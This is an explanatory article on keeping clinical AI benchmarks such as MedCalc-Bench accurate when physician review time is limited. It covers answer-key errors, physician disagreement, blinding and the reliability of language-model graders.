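# Keeping clinical AI benchmarks correct and current when physician review time is scarce

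## Clinical benchmarks, their answer keys and the physicians who check them

A clinical benchmark is a fixed set of medical test items with an answer key and a grading rule. Researchers and AI companies use them to score large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, on tasks that resemble a clinician's work, such as answering licensing-exam questions, reaching a diagnosis or calculating a patient's risk of stroke. Each item pairs a patient note or short case description with a question, and the answer key contains the benchmark makers' reference answer. A program compares the model's output with the reference answer, and the grading rule determines how close the two must be for the output to count as correct. The model's score is usually the percentage of items it gets right.

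Benchmark makers often divide their items into a training split and a test split. Developers may use the training split to improve a model, but they keep the test split for measurement because a model that has seen the test answers can score well from memory alone.

The grading program has no medical knowledge beyond the answer key. If the stored answer to an item is 9 but the correct answer is 11, the program marks 11 wrong and 9 right. Someone therefore has to check the key, and for many clinical questions only a physician can do that.

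### How researchers built MedCalc-Bench

Clinicians routinely use calculators that turn a few facts about a patient into one number, such as an estimate of kidney function or a pneumonia severity score. Khandekar, Jin and colleagues (2024) built *MedCalc-Bench* to measure whether language models could do these calculations from a written patient note. The group, led from the US National Library of Medicine, chose 55 calculators that the medical website MDCalc lists as popular. Of these, 36 apply an equation and 19 add up points for the criteria a patient meets.

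Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, a Stanford re-audit of the benchmark, reproduce one of its items. The note describes an 87-year-old man with fever and liver dysfunction. The task is to give his creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, by the Cockcroft-Gault equation. For a man, the equation is:

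creatinine clearance = (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × serum creatinine)

The patient weighs 48 kg and his serum creatinine is 1.4 mg/dL, so the result is (53 × 48) ÷ (72 × 1.4) = 25.238 mL per minute. The item stores that number as the reference answer, along with a worked explanation and limits 5% below and above it (23.976 and 26.500). Any answer between the limits counts as correct. This tolerance applies to laboratory values, physical measurements and drug doses, but dates and point scores must match exactly.

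Khandekar and colleagues built much of the key with language models. They began with Open-Patients, a collection of more than 180,000 public patient notes, about 167,000 of them from published case reports and most of the rest from exam questions. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, picked out notes that contained values relevant to each calculator. GPT-4, OpenAI's stronger model at the time, then extracted the values. The team kept a note if it contained every number the calculator needed and at least half of all the required attributes. A Python script for each calculator then computed the reference answer from the extracted values. If a note did not mention a yes-or-no attribute, such as a history of heart failure, the script treated the attribute as absent. Open-Patients had no usable notes for 21 calculators, so the team generated notes from templates or asked clinicians to write them.

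The finished benchmark had 1,047 test items and 10,053 training items. Medical professionals verified and corrected the values that GPT-4 had extracted for the test items, but not those for the training items. GPT-4 was the best of the models tested and got 50.9% of the test items right.

### Extraction and aggregation: the LACE score

Calculating a score from a note takes two stages, which Ye and colleagues illustrate with the LACE index. LACE is short enough to work through in full, though it is not one of the 55 calculators in MedCalc-Bench. Hospitals use it to estimate how likely a patient is to die early or return unexpectedly after discharge. The example patient is a 72-year-old man with diabetes who came in through the emergency department with worsening heart failure and stayed for 4 days. The note gives his Charlson comorbidity index, a summary score of long-term illness, as 2. He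 had visited the emergency department twice in the previous five months.

| Component | Value in the note | Points |
|---|---|---|
| L: length of stay | 4 days | 4 |
| A: acute (emergency) admission | Yes | 3 |
| C: Charlson comorbidity index | 2 | 2 |
| E: emergency visits in the past six months | 2 | 2 |
| LACE score | | 11 |

The index runs from 0 to 19. *Assessing the Performance of a Modified LACE Index (LACE-rt)* (El Morr, Ginsburg and colleagues, 2017) treats a score of 10 or more as high risk, so a score of 11 puts this man in the high-risk group.

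Extraction means finding the four values in the note, and aggregation means converting them to points and adding the points. Let C be the note and q₁ to q₄ the four sub-questions, such as "how long did the patient stay?". Extraction gives xᵢ = f(C, qᵢ) for each sub-question, and aggregation gives the score y = g(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄). A clinician or a language model performs the extraction f. The aggregation g is a fixed rule that, for example, gives 5 points for a stay of eight days and 5 points for a comorbidity index of 4 or more.

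Mistakes at the two stages spread differently. If the reader overlooks one emergency visit, this man's score falls to 10 and no other item changes. If the script omits the 3 points for an emergency admission, his score falls to 8, below the high-risk threshold, and every other emergency patient also scores 3 points too low. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, found that a misspelled variable name in the script for the Charlson index removed the liver-disease points from every patient with liver disease. A programmer can repair such a fault once, by comparing the script with the published rule, but someone has to read the note to find an extraction error.

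Sometimes the scoring rule itself is open to dispute. The example takes the man's comorbidity index as 2. Under the weights that El Morr and colleagues list, heart failure counts for 2 points and uncomplicated diabetes for 1, which makes the index 3 and the LACE score 12. Both totals mean high risk, but exact-match grading accepts only one of them. Deciding which weights the question intends takes clinical knowledge as well as arithmetic.

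### Why physician hours are the limit

A benchmark needs many items to separate models of similar ability. If a model gets 70% of 50 items right, the 95% margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. With 1,047 items, it is about 3 points. But each reference answer may require a physician to read a chart and exercise judgement, so datasets that physicians label entirely by hand tend to be small, as Ye and colleagues observe. Khandekar and colleagues say the difficulty of manual verification limited the size of their own dataset, even with GPT-4 doing the first pass.

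Language models offered a way to ease the shortage of physician time, since they can search thousands of notes at low cost. But this is circular, because AI systems then help write the answer key that researchers use to grade AI systems. Checking the key still requires scarce physician time. As Ye and colleagues write, "GPU hours are elastic; physician hours are not." A team can rent more processors to run ten times as many automatic checks, but to get ten times as many physician checks, it has to find specialists in the right fields who can take time away from patients.

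*EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about hospital discharge summaries, used 12 medical experts for a three-week stage of review and revision. For *PhysicianBench* (2026), 11 clinicians checked tasks that the developers had derived from real specialist consultations. The clinicians did not have to write the clinical answers, because a specialist had already provided them in each case.

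The largest effort concerned training data. Ding, Bian and colleagues (2026) report in *SafeMed-R1* that 160 physicians in 14 specialties reviewed 362,130 candidate items over two months. At least two licensed clinicians approved each of the 311,088 items that the team kept. If all of those approvals came from the 160 physicians, each physician averaged about 65 a day with no days off. That leaves roughly seven minutes per approval in an eight-hour day with no other work, so physicians on a project of this size can give most items only a quick look.

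How long a proper check takes depends on what the physician has to do:

- **Comparing answers.** In *Inflated Excellence or True Performance?* (2025), three clinical doctoral students needed about 2 minutes to analyse a medical question and two model responses. The authors cite even this as an obstacle to using more questions.
- **Working a case.** In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a randomised trial, physicians with conventional resources spent a median of 565 seconds, a little over 9 minutes, on each diagnostic case.
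- **Writing a grading standard.** Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, had 20 clinicians write rubrics, which are weighted lists of criteria for grading an AI-written clinical note. The work took 919 clinician hours. The authors put the cost at 17.7 minutes and about $29.50 per accepted rubric, against $0.02 for a rubric that a language model writes.
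- **Adapting a case to another country.** Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, adapted 80 cases from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with physician-written grading criteria, to Japanese practice. They planned for 60 minutes and about 11,000 yen per case.

The clinicians in the rubric study created 5,797 rubrics, of which 1,646 were used, so each rubric in use took closer to 34 minutes of their time. Several of the study's authors work for Canvas Medical, which develops the software being evaluated. In the Japanese project, a language model drafted the changes first, and specialists rewrote only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch. This saved the physicians writing, but they still had to read and judge every case, and their work took about 80 hours in total. The commercial model calls cost about $60.

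Physicians' pay varies as much as the time they spend. *ProMedical* (2026) reports paying 10 licensed physicians $4 per item. The rubric study's figures imply about $100 an hour. At that rate, $4 would pay for less than two and a half minutes of a physician's time.

At 565 seconds per item, one physician would need roughly 164 hours to review the test split of MedCalc-Bench and 1,740 hours, close to a full working year, to review both splits. At $100 an hour, that would cost about $16,000 and $174,000 respectively. The true figures could differ considerably, since calculating a body mass index takes less time than making a diagnosis, and an intensive-care score with 20 inputs may take more. A second opinion on each item would double the total, and some items would need another review when medical guidelines change. A large AI company could afford this, but an academic group usually cannot,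 and funding does not guarantee that specialists will have time. In the Stanford re-audit, three physicians recomputed 50 items.

An answer key saves physician time. Once a physician has settled a reference answer, a program can grade any number of models against it with little extra effort, but any mistake in the key carries over into the grading of every model.

### Reference answers as training rewards

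Developers also use reference answers to train models through reinforcement learning. A program assigns a numerical reward to each of the model's outputs, and the training procedure makes outputs with high rewards more likely. With a benchmark like MedCalc-Bench, the reward can come directly from the answer key. The model attempts a training item several times, and the program might give 1 to each attempt that matches the reference answer under the grading rule and 0 to the rest. Over thousands of items, the model shifts towards whatever answers the key lists as correct.

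Reinforcement learning is well established for medical calculation. Krohn-Grimberghe surveyed published results on MedCalc-Bench and found that a system trained this way scored highest, at about 74%. *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (2025) introduced a reinforcement-learning environment for medical calculations. Developers who take their rewards from the MedCalc-Bench training split rely on answers that its authors did not verify by hand. A wrong answer in that split rewards the model for making the same mistake, whereas one in the test split misstates what the model can do.

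MedCalc-Bench remains in use. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) uses a corrected release as its main test, citing audits that found many of the original answers erroneous, ambiguous or impossible to compute. People who maintain such a benchmark need to determine which stored answers are wrong, which ones physicians should check first given how few they can check, and whether the benchmark can then be used to compare models, train them, or decide that one is fit to use with patients.

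## What counts as the correct answer when physicians disagree

Nobody can observe the correct answer to a clinical item directly, so people have to estimate it. Ye and colleagues define it as the answer a conscientious physician would give for a particular note and question, and they treat the reference answer as an estimate of it. The estimate can be wrong because someone misread the note or misapplied the scoring rule. The correct answer itself can also be unclear, for example when the note omits the time of a measurement or two versions of a guideline are in use. If the note lacks an input that the calculator requires, a conscientious physician may abstain, and abstention is then the correct answer.

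This definition works best when conscientious physicians would all give the same answer. When they would not, benchmark makers have to decide whether the correct answer is a single value or a distribution (the share of competent physicians who would give each answer).

### A single value or a distribution

A patient who weighs 70 kg and is 1.75 m tall has a body mass index of 22.9, and a physician who gets another figure has made a mistake. Asking more physicians a question like this protects against mistakes but reveals nothing else about the answer.

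A coma score is harder to settle when the note is incomplete. The Glasgow Coma Scale adds points for eye opening (1 to 4), speech (1 to 5) and movement (1 to 6). Suppose the admitting doctor wrote that the patient opens her eyes to voice (3 points) and is confused (4 points), but wrote nothing about movement. One physician assumes that a patient who can talk also obeys commands, adds 6 points for movement and answers 13. Another abstains. Both are competent, so physicians' answers form a distribution, perhaps 60% for 13 and 40% for abstention. But they disagree because the note omits movement, and one more sentence describing it would resolve the disagreement.

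Physicians can disagree about the quality of advice even when they have all the facts. For example, if a parent asks about a child's fever, physicians who tolerate different amounts of risk may disagree about whether a reply urges emergency care strongly enough.

Research on medical images offers many examples of physicians disagreeing. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026), five radiologists labelled 500 chest X-ray samples. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, all five said yes on 32 records and no on 200, so they disagreed on more than half. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) uses bone marrow cell counting to argue that a majority vote suppresses such disagreement. A model with 94% accuracy against majority-vote labels matches the convention behind those labels 94% of the time, which is a weaker claim than being right 94% of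 the time. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) adds that a single stored label hides the difference between a two-to-one vote and a unanimous one.

The alternative is a soft label, which records the share of physicians who gave each answer. In one version of soft grading, an output earns credit equal to the share of physicians who gave the same answer. If two physicians of three answer 13 and one abstains, an output of 13 earns two-thirds of a point and an abstention earns one-third. The abstention would still earn that third even if the physician who abstained had misread the note.

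A distribution of answers is therefore the best reference where physicians still disagree after comparing their reasons. If the comparison resolves the disagreement, the item has a single correct answer and one of the physicians made a mistake. If it shows that the note is missing information, the maintainers can add it or make abstention the reference answer. Most items in MedCalc-Bench have a single answer once the note is complete and the scoring rule is explicit, but many judgements about advice do not.

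### Where disagreement comes from in HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench includes cases judged by more than one physician. For each case, a physician reads a conversation, a model's response and one criterion, and marks whether the response meets the criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

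Physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. They marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so two physicians marking at random in that proportion would agree on about 65% of cases. The actual rate is a little over a third of the way from that chance level to perfect agreement.

Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a statistical model that divides the variance of the met/not-met labels among three sources:

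| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician (some mark more leniently than others) | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Rubric criterion (some are easier to meet) | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The remainder includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences between good and bad responses, because the model has no separate term for the individual case. The dispute rate allows a rough split. When two physicians mark the same case, the variance within that case is half the probability that they differ, or about 0.11. Disagreement therefore accounts for nearly three-quarters of the remainder.

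Because the physician share is small, replacing harsh or lenient graders would do little to reduce disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the dispute rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. A physician may be strict on one case and lenient on the next, or may judge the same case differently from day to day. HealthBench's data cannot separate these explanations, because no physician graded the same case twice. When pathologists re-read breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality, they matched their own earlier reading only 53% of the time.

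The most useful result concerns the reason for uncertainty. For 8,526 cases, a separate group of physicians had already tagged the conversation by its kind of uncertainty.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55 (95% confidence interval 2.13 to 3.06). Genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference, possibly because physicians can agree that a good response should admit the evidence is unsettled even if they would choose different treatments. If so, the result may not apply to items that ask which treatment to choose.

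Benchmark maintainers should therefore repair an item before asking more physicians to review it. A repair might add a missing value, name the guideline version or reword the question. If a note omits the patient's potassium level, a second physician reading the same note cannot supply it. More reviewers would measure the disagreement more precisely but would not remove its cause.

The evidence for this advice is limited. The uncertainty tags explain only about 3% of the variance in disagreement, so they are poor at predicting which cases physicians will dispute. Physicians disagreed on only 28.0% of the cases with missing context or ambiguous wording, and they also disagreed on 13.2% of the cases with no uncertainty. Repairs could still prevent many disputes. The tagged cases contain about 1,640 disputes, a rate of 19%. If repairs lowered the 28.0% rate to 13.2%, about 500 of those disputes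 would disappear, nearly a third of the total.

That estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the missing information caused all of the extra disagreement. HealthBench applies different criteria to different types of conversation, so the groups may also differ in what the physicians had to judge. Some conversations omit a fact deliberately because a good response should ask for it. Adding the fact would stop the item from testing that skill, so clarifying the criterion is a better repair. Repair is still a sensible first step because it can remove the cause of a dispute, but two-thirds of the disputes would remain even on the optimistic estimate, so many items will need further readings afterwards.

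### One reader or two

MedEvalArena shows how much a single physician's answer can differ from an adjudicated one. In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026) had six language models write board-style multiple-choice questions and vote on which were valid, producing a 300-question exam. Five board-certified physicians then answered a sample of 90 questions. Thirty of these had one physician's answer each, and the other 60 had two. When the two physicians disagreed, a third panel member also answered, and the majority decided.

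Physicians matched the key on 22 of the 30 singly rated questions (73.3%, 95% interval 55.6% to 85.8%) and, after adjudication, on 55 of the 60 doubly rated questions (91.7%, 95% interval 81.9% to 96.4%). The two groups contained different questions and the intervals overlap slightly, so the true gap may be smaller than the observed 18 points. The paired physicians' agreement rate, 41 of 60 questions (68.3%), gives another estimate of accuracy. If physicians who agree are either both right or both wrong, and physicians err independently, that rate implies that each is right about 80% of the time. A majority of three would then be right about 90% of the time, close to the adjudicated result.

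The improvement in accuracy depends on the third reader. Suppose each reader is right with probability q on a yes/no item and a coin toss settles any split. Two readers then reach the right answer with probability q² + q(1 − q) = q, the same as one reader. The second reader adds no accuracy but does show which items need a third. In MedEvalArena, the 60 doubly rated questions took 120 initial readings and 19 tie-breaks, or 139 readings in all. The same number of readings could have covered 139 questions once each.

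Whether to collect one label on each of many items or several labels on each of fewer items depends on the purpose. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don’t Label Twice*, proved that one label per item is the better use of a sufficiently large budget when the aim is to find the more accurate of two models on yes/no questions. If readers are right with probability q, label errors shrink the measured gap between the models to 2q − 1 times its true size, which is 60% when readers are right 80% of the time. Taking the majority of three such readers raises label accuracy to 89.6% and the measured gap to 79% of its true size, making the gap about 1.3 times as large. Using those three readings on three different items triples the sample, which improves precision by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports the same pattern in real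 ratings, where rankings from n documents rated once were more stable than rankings from half as many documents rated twice.

The theorem's conclusion can fail to hold if label errors systematically favour the worse model, or if new items are expensive. The first exception matters for clinical benchmarks because an answer key that language models helped to write may contain the same mistakes as one of the models being tested.

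Every item in a maintained answer key has to be correct, whereas a ranking of two models can still be right despite many scattered errors. A reasonable compromise is to have one physician review many items, add a second where the first disagrees with the stored answer, and add a third if the dispute continues. The MedCalc-Bench audit used one physician per item.

If the target is a distribution of answers, one or two readers per item are too few. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) ran simulations on ratings of toxic comments, chatbot safety and similar subjective material. Adding items helped most when the goal was to match the majority answer, but capturing the range of opinion often took more than 10 raters per item. The peer-reviewed version, *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026), found that 1,000 ratings or fewer could be enough in total. None of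 these ratings came from physicians. At the 565 seconds per diagnostic case in the randomised trial described earlier, 1,000 physician readings would take about 157 hours and, at 10 readings per item, cover only 100 items.

### Blinding and anchoring

Extra readings help only if the readers judge independently. Readers who have already seen an answer tend to stay close to it, which is called anchoring. A physician who sees a stored coma score of 13 may look for reasons to accept it, whereas one who starts from the note might notice that nobody recorded the patient's movement. Blinding prevents anchoring by withholding the answer. For most items, Ye and colleagues gave their physicians only the note and the question, and hid both the original answer and the newly computed one.

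Prem and colleagues blinded readers to which language model had written each question, to guard against prejudice for or against a particular model. They also hid the first two physicians' answers from tie-breakers so that those answers could not anchor them.

In the same study, readers flagged 17 of the 90 questions as possibly inaccurate or illogical. Another physician, who had access to the medical search tool OpenEvidence, reviewed all 17 and found the original answer correct every time. The answer key may well have been right, but the paper does not describe blinding this physician to the stored answers, and a reviewer anchored by them would tend to reach the same result. Similarly, specialists working on the Japanese adaptation of HealthBench may have rewritten so few criteria because the language model's draft was good, because it anchored them, or both.

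Hiding the stored answer from reviewers takes more time, because the physician has to work through the case instead of checking someone else's reasoning. It also withholds information that could help, such as an explanation that points to a line in the note the physician overlooked. Reviewers can still get most of the benefit of that information if they record a blind answer first, then look at the stored answer and its explanation. If they change their minds, they should record both answers and the reason.

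### Whether model graders can stand in for physicians

A model grader is a language model that evaluates other models' outputs, usually against a rubric. A Mayo Clinic review in *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader that took 22 seconds to assess a clinical summary, compared with about 10 minutes for a physician.

Researchers usually test a grader by comparing its agreement with physicians to physicians' agreement with one another. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li et al., 2026) did this on 82,500 met/not-met decisions about answers to Chinese clinical cases. It measured agreement with macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights "met" and "not met" equally, so a grader cannot do well by always choosing the more common verdict. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee et al., 2026) compared graders with physicians on five clinical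 tasks. Shah and colleagues compared the rankings produced by clinicians' rubrics with those from a language model's rubrics, using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to +1 for identical ones.

| Source and task | Measure | Physician with physician | Model with physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, as Borgohain and Mariathas report it | Agreement | 55–75% | 55–75% |
| Zheng and colleagues, GPT-5.1 | Macro-F1 | 0.772 | 0.759 |
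| Zheng and colleagues, grader trained on physicians' labels | Macro-F1 | 0.772 | 0.826 |
| Buckley and colleagues, difficult published diagnoses | Agreement | 92% | 87% |
| Buckley and colleagues, emergency diagnoses | Agreement | 88% | 91% |
| Buckley and colleagues, patient management | Agreement | 95% | 84% |
| Shah and colleagues, experiments 1–4 | Kendall's tau | 0.47–0.57 | 0.34–0.44 |
| Shah and colleagues, experiments 5–7 | Kendall's tau | 0.38–0.43 | 0.42–0.46 |

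The figures from Buckley and colleagues are for the best of three proprietary models on each task, and no single model matched physicians on all five tasks. On a set of diagnostic cases with a 19-point rubric, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with physicians on 68% of responses, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 30% and 28%. The three models' average scores for the same responses differed by up to 17 percentage points, so the choice of grader alone could determine whether a system appeared to pass. Similarly, in the study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of criteria as met, while the two physician groups marked 51.0% and 54.3%.

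In Shah and colleagues' later experiments, the model agreed with the clinicians more than they agreed with one another, mainly because agreement among the clinicians fell. The model's agreement with them rose only slightly. A grader can therefore reach "physician-level agreement" because agreement among physicians has fallen.

Agreement also varies by criterion. Genovese and colleagues describe a study in which five model graders assessed 1,080 answers to patients' questions. On average, the graders matched the physicians' label 97.6% of the time on whether an answer fitted the scientific consensus, but only 68.2% on whether it left out important content and 48.6% on empathy. *AI Consilium* (2026) therefore recommends checking a grader against physicians separately for each criterion.

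Even close agreement with physicians does not show that a grader is correct, because an accurate grader and a less accurate one can agree with them equally often. Suppose physicians are right on 80% of yes/no items. A grader that is right on 90%, and whose mistakes are unrelated to theirs, will agree with them 74% of the time. A grader that is right on only 70% will also agree with them 74% of the time if it and the physicians are wrong on the same 12% of items.

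Training a grader on physicians' labels raises its agreement with them but doesn't establish which answer is correct when they disagree. Buckley and colleagues trained a grader on physicians' scores from as few as two cases per task, and it matched or exceeded agreement between physicians on three of the five tasks. They note that it inherits the preferences and biases of the panel it learned from. Reproducing the judgments of a broad, representative panel may be good enough for advice, where the target is the range of competent opinion. But for a risk score with a single correct answer, the grader would also reproduce the panel's mistakes.

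A better test uses items whose correct answer the researchers already know. In the study of patients' questions, the researchers also wrote 35 plausible answers to contradict the medical consensus, and the five graders missed only one, a subtle misstatement about how a rare virus spreads. This is direct evidence that the graders can recognise false medical statements. Noticing that a patient's note lacks a fact is a different skill. A benchmark team could test it the same way, by deleting a required value from complete notes and counting how often the grader still accepts a numerical answer.

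## How reference answers go wrong

Some notes in MedCalc-Bench lack a value that the calculator needs, yet the original key has a number or a date for every item. A key can also be wrong because whoever built it misread a value or applied the wrong scoring rule. The question may not suit the patient, or may not make clear which of several visits it refers to. Exam-style questions can also lack information or have more than one defensible option. The kind of fault affects who can find it, how many items share it and how to repair it.

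### Misread values

Ye and colleagues reproduce an item about a 58-year-old man with diabetes who came to an emergency department drowsy and short of breath, with dangerously acidic blood. The question asks for his albumin-corrected anion gap, which estimates how much unmeasured acid is in the blood. Albumin is a blood protein that affects the gap, so the formula adjusts for it:

corrected gap = sodium − (chloride + bicarbonate) + 2.5 × (4 − albumin)

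The note gives a sodium level of 136, chloride of 101 and bicarbonate of 5, so the anion gap before correction for albumin is 30 mEq/L. It does not give an albumin level, and GPT-4 apparently used the man's haemoglobin level, 17.1 g/dL, instead. That made the correction −32.75 and the reference answer −2.75. An albumin level of 17.1 g/dL is physiologically impossible. Any level from 2 to 5 g/dL would give a corrected gap between 27.5 and 35, which fits a man with such acidic blood.

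The right response is to abstain, because the note has no albumin level to replace the misread value, and the correct number can't be calculated without one.

A program could have caught this mistake by searching the extracted values for albumin levels above, say, 6 g/dL. Such range checks are easy to run and need no physician, but they cannot catch a plausible value from the wrong day.

### Wrong scoring rules

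Ye and colleagues also found that the script for the Glasgow Coma Scale counted one feature twice, which made the stored score too high. Suppose a patient scores 2 for eye opening, 2 for speech and 4 for movement. The correct total is 8, which clinicians usually class as severe, but counting movement twice gives 12, which they would class as moderate. A range check would not catch the mistake because 12 is a possible score.

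Krohn-Grimberghe looked for such mistakes in the scripts for all 55 calculators. The audit compared each script with the original publication, MDCalc's documentation or a clinical guideline, and ran tests on it. It reports over 20 errors in four categories, although the category counts add up to 20:

| Category | Errors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Logic and formulas | 9 | A factor of 0.13 instead of 2.4 for converting fentanyl patches to an equivalent morphine dose; a missing criterion in SIRS, a score for body-wide inflammation |
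| Implementation | 5 | Misspelt keys in the Charlson index and a cardiac risk index; broken file paths |
| Thresholds | 3 | 4 points instead of 6 for a blood urea nitrogen level of exactly 70 in a score for stomach bleeding |
| Precision and rounding | 3 | Rounding partway through a steroid dose conversion |

In the Charlson script, the key for liver disease was misspelt as "liver_diease". It matched no extracted value, so the script left out the liver points without an error message. In APACHE II, an intensive-care severity score, two parts of the code used different names for the same attribute, so patients lost their points for chronic illness.

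The number of coding errors is a poor guide to the number of wrong answers. The Charlson error affects every patient with liver disease, whereas the bleeding-score error affects only patients exactly on the threshold. A broken file path may stop a script without changing any stored answer. The list also includes an update from the MELD-Na liver score to a newer edition, MELD 3.0, and the older answer may be correct if the question asks for MELD-Na.

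Krohn-Grimberghe also examined 58 items that GPT-5.2 Thinking, a strong OpenAI model, was still marked wrong on when the prompt included the formula. The audit attributed 29 to the model and 19 to the key or the grading, and left 10 undecided. The APACHE II mismatch accounted for 10 of the 19.

One researcher completed the project over four weekends, using language models for much of the code review and testing. Checking scoring rules therefore takes far less physician time than checking extracted values, though a clinician may still have to decide which edition of a score the question refers to.

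### Questions that do not suit the patient

A calculation can use the right values and the right formula and still be meaningless. High blood glucose draws water into the bloodstream and dilutes the sodium there, so clinicians use a correction to estimate the sodium level without that dilution. One MedCalc-Bench item applies this correction to a 55-year-old woman with liver tumours whose glucose was 33 mg/dL, which is dangerously low. The script computed:

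141 + 0.024 × (33 − 100) = 139.392

The reference answer's arithmetic is correct, but it adjusts the patient's sodium for high glucose, which she did not have. With the 5% tolerance, the grading program accepts anything from about 132.4 to 146.4, so a model passes if it copies the measured sodium of 141 from the note and fails if it explains why the correction does not apply.

This fault is harder to detect automatically than a missing value, because every input is present. The maintainers would have to check each patient against the conditions for using the calculator, such as a glucose level above normal. A clinician could write these conditions once per calculator, and a program could then check the numerical ones for every item.

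### Unstated time points

Many notes cover weeks or months of a patient's care. The physicians in the Stanford re-audit said that questions often did not specify whether to calculate the score at admission, at the worst point of the illness or at discharge. Ye and colleagues list eight items as examples.

Krohn-Grimberghe describes a 51-year-old man weighing 49 kg whose serum creatinine was 1.0 mg/dL at an outpatient visit on 28 July 2016 and 2.0 mg/dL in an emergency department six days later. The Cockcroft-Gault equation gives a creatinine clearance of 60.6 mL per minute with the July value and 30.3 with the August value. A doctor might prescribe different drug doses depending on which visit's value is used.

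The audit counts the August value as correct, under a rule that all values should come from the first emergency or inpatient admission. The rule is reasonable, but a doctor choosing a dose at discharge would want the latest result. The Cockcroft-Gault question that Ye and colleagues reproduce contains long instructions on which body weight to use but doesn't mention a visit. Even with the admission rule, the man's height and weight had to come from the July visit because the emergency record lacked them.

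When Krohn-Grimberghe added the admission rule and other step-by-step guidance to the prompt, accuracy rose by 0.5 percentage points for one model and fell by 1.5 for another. Either few items depend on the choice of visit, or the answer key does not follow the rule consistently. Maintainers can avoid ambiguity about which visit is meant by naming it in the question.

*ObGynLongBench* (Xiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) has 1,500 questions drawn from the records of 976 pregnancies. Each question concerns a decision on a particular date, and the team removed everything recorded after that date. By then a record contained 479 laboratory results on average. The cut-off stops a model from using results that the clinicians did not yet have, but the question must still make clear which of several earlier results counts.

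### Missing information and ambiguous options

Exam-style benchmarks rarely use a scoring script, so most of their faults are in the questions and answer options. The best known of these benchmarks is MedQA, whose English-language test set has questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

In *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), which introduced the Med-Gemini models, Google researchers had clinicians recheck the MedQA test set. The clinicians looked for missing information, wrong reference answers and questions where more than one option could be correct. To account for disagreement among the clinicians, the researchers repeatedly sampled three ratings for each question and removed questions rated faulty by a majority or by all three.

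The clinicians agreed well about missing information and wrong answers, but ambiguity was harder to judge because most of the questions ask for the "best" or "most likely" option. With the other faulty questions removed, clinicians chose an average of 1.065 options, so they accepted more than one option in at most 6.5% of ratings. The true share of ambiguous questions could be higher, because the clinicians saw the stored answer before giving this rating, which may have anchored them.

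Removing questions with wrong reference answers changed Med-Gemini's accuracy most. Removing questions that lacked information, such as an image, made little difference, perhaps because the remaining text and the options often suggest the expected answer. If so, the benchmark credits the model for guessing the intended answer.

Spotting some kinds of missing information takes no medical training. A program or a non-clinician could, for example, screen for questions that refer to an image that isn't included.

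Language models can sometimes detect wrong reference answers too. In *Medmarks*, a collection of 30 medical benchmarks, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) report that some newer models could correct poor reference answers when grading. They consider this both a benefit and a problem. Such a grader may also override correct reference answers.

*From Small to Large* (2026) used a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to audit the reference answers to 612 exam-style questions. The model answered each question itself before judging the reference answer, and it did not see other models' answers. A second model reviewer then tried to defend the reference answer against each objection, and 125 of the 136 objections held up.

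The surviving objections were mostly about ambiguity. Among 445 questions on which four leading models disagreed, 60 objections survived:

| Objection to the key | Questions |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous or flawed question | 39 |
| Another option equally defensible | 15 |
| Wrong answer | 4 |
| Outdated answer | 2 |

Objections survived much more often when the models agreed with one another but not with the key. On 94 questions, all twelve models missed the keyed answer and at least eight chose the same alternative. Objections survived for 59 of these (63%), compared with 13% of the 445. But the auditor may share misconceptions with the models that chose the alternative, and no physician had settled the cases. The team released the flagged questions for clinicians to review.

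### Faults that repeat across many items

The largest published deletion from MedCalc-Bench shows how many items a shared fault can spoil. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, a study presented at the EMNLP conference on language processing, reviewed the test split with clinicians and removed 108 of what they count as 1,048 items (10.3%). They gave these reasons:

| Items removed | Fault |
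|---|---|
| All estimated due dates | Mistyped equation |
| All APACHE II scores | 4 points for an oxygen gradient above 349 mmHg, where the published rule gives 3 points from 350 to 499 and 4 from 500 |
| All QTc intervals by the Bazett formula (a heart-rhythm measure) | Question asks for seconds, key uses milliseconds |
| All Caprini scores (risk of blood clots) | Every woman gets a point intended for pregnancy and related conditions |
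| 45 items with negative answers | Lower and upper limits reversed |
| One FeverPAIN score (for sore throats) | Wrong reference answer |

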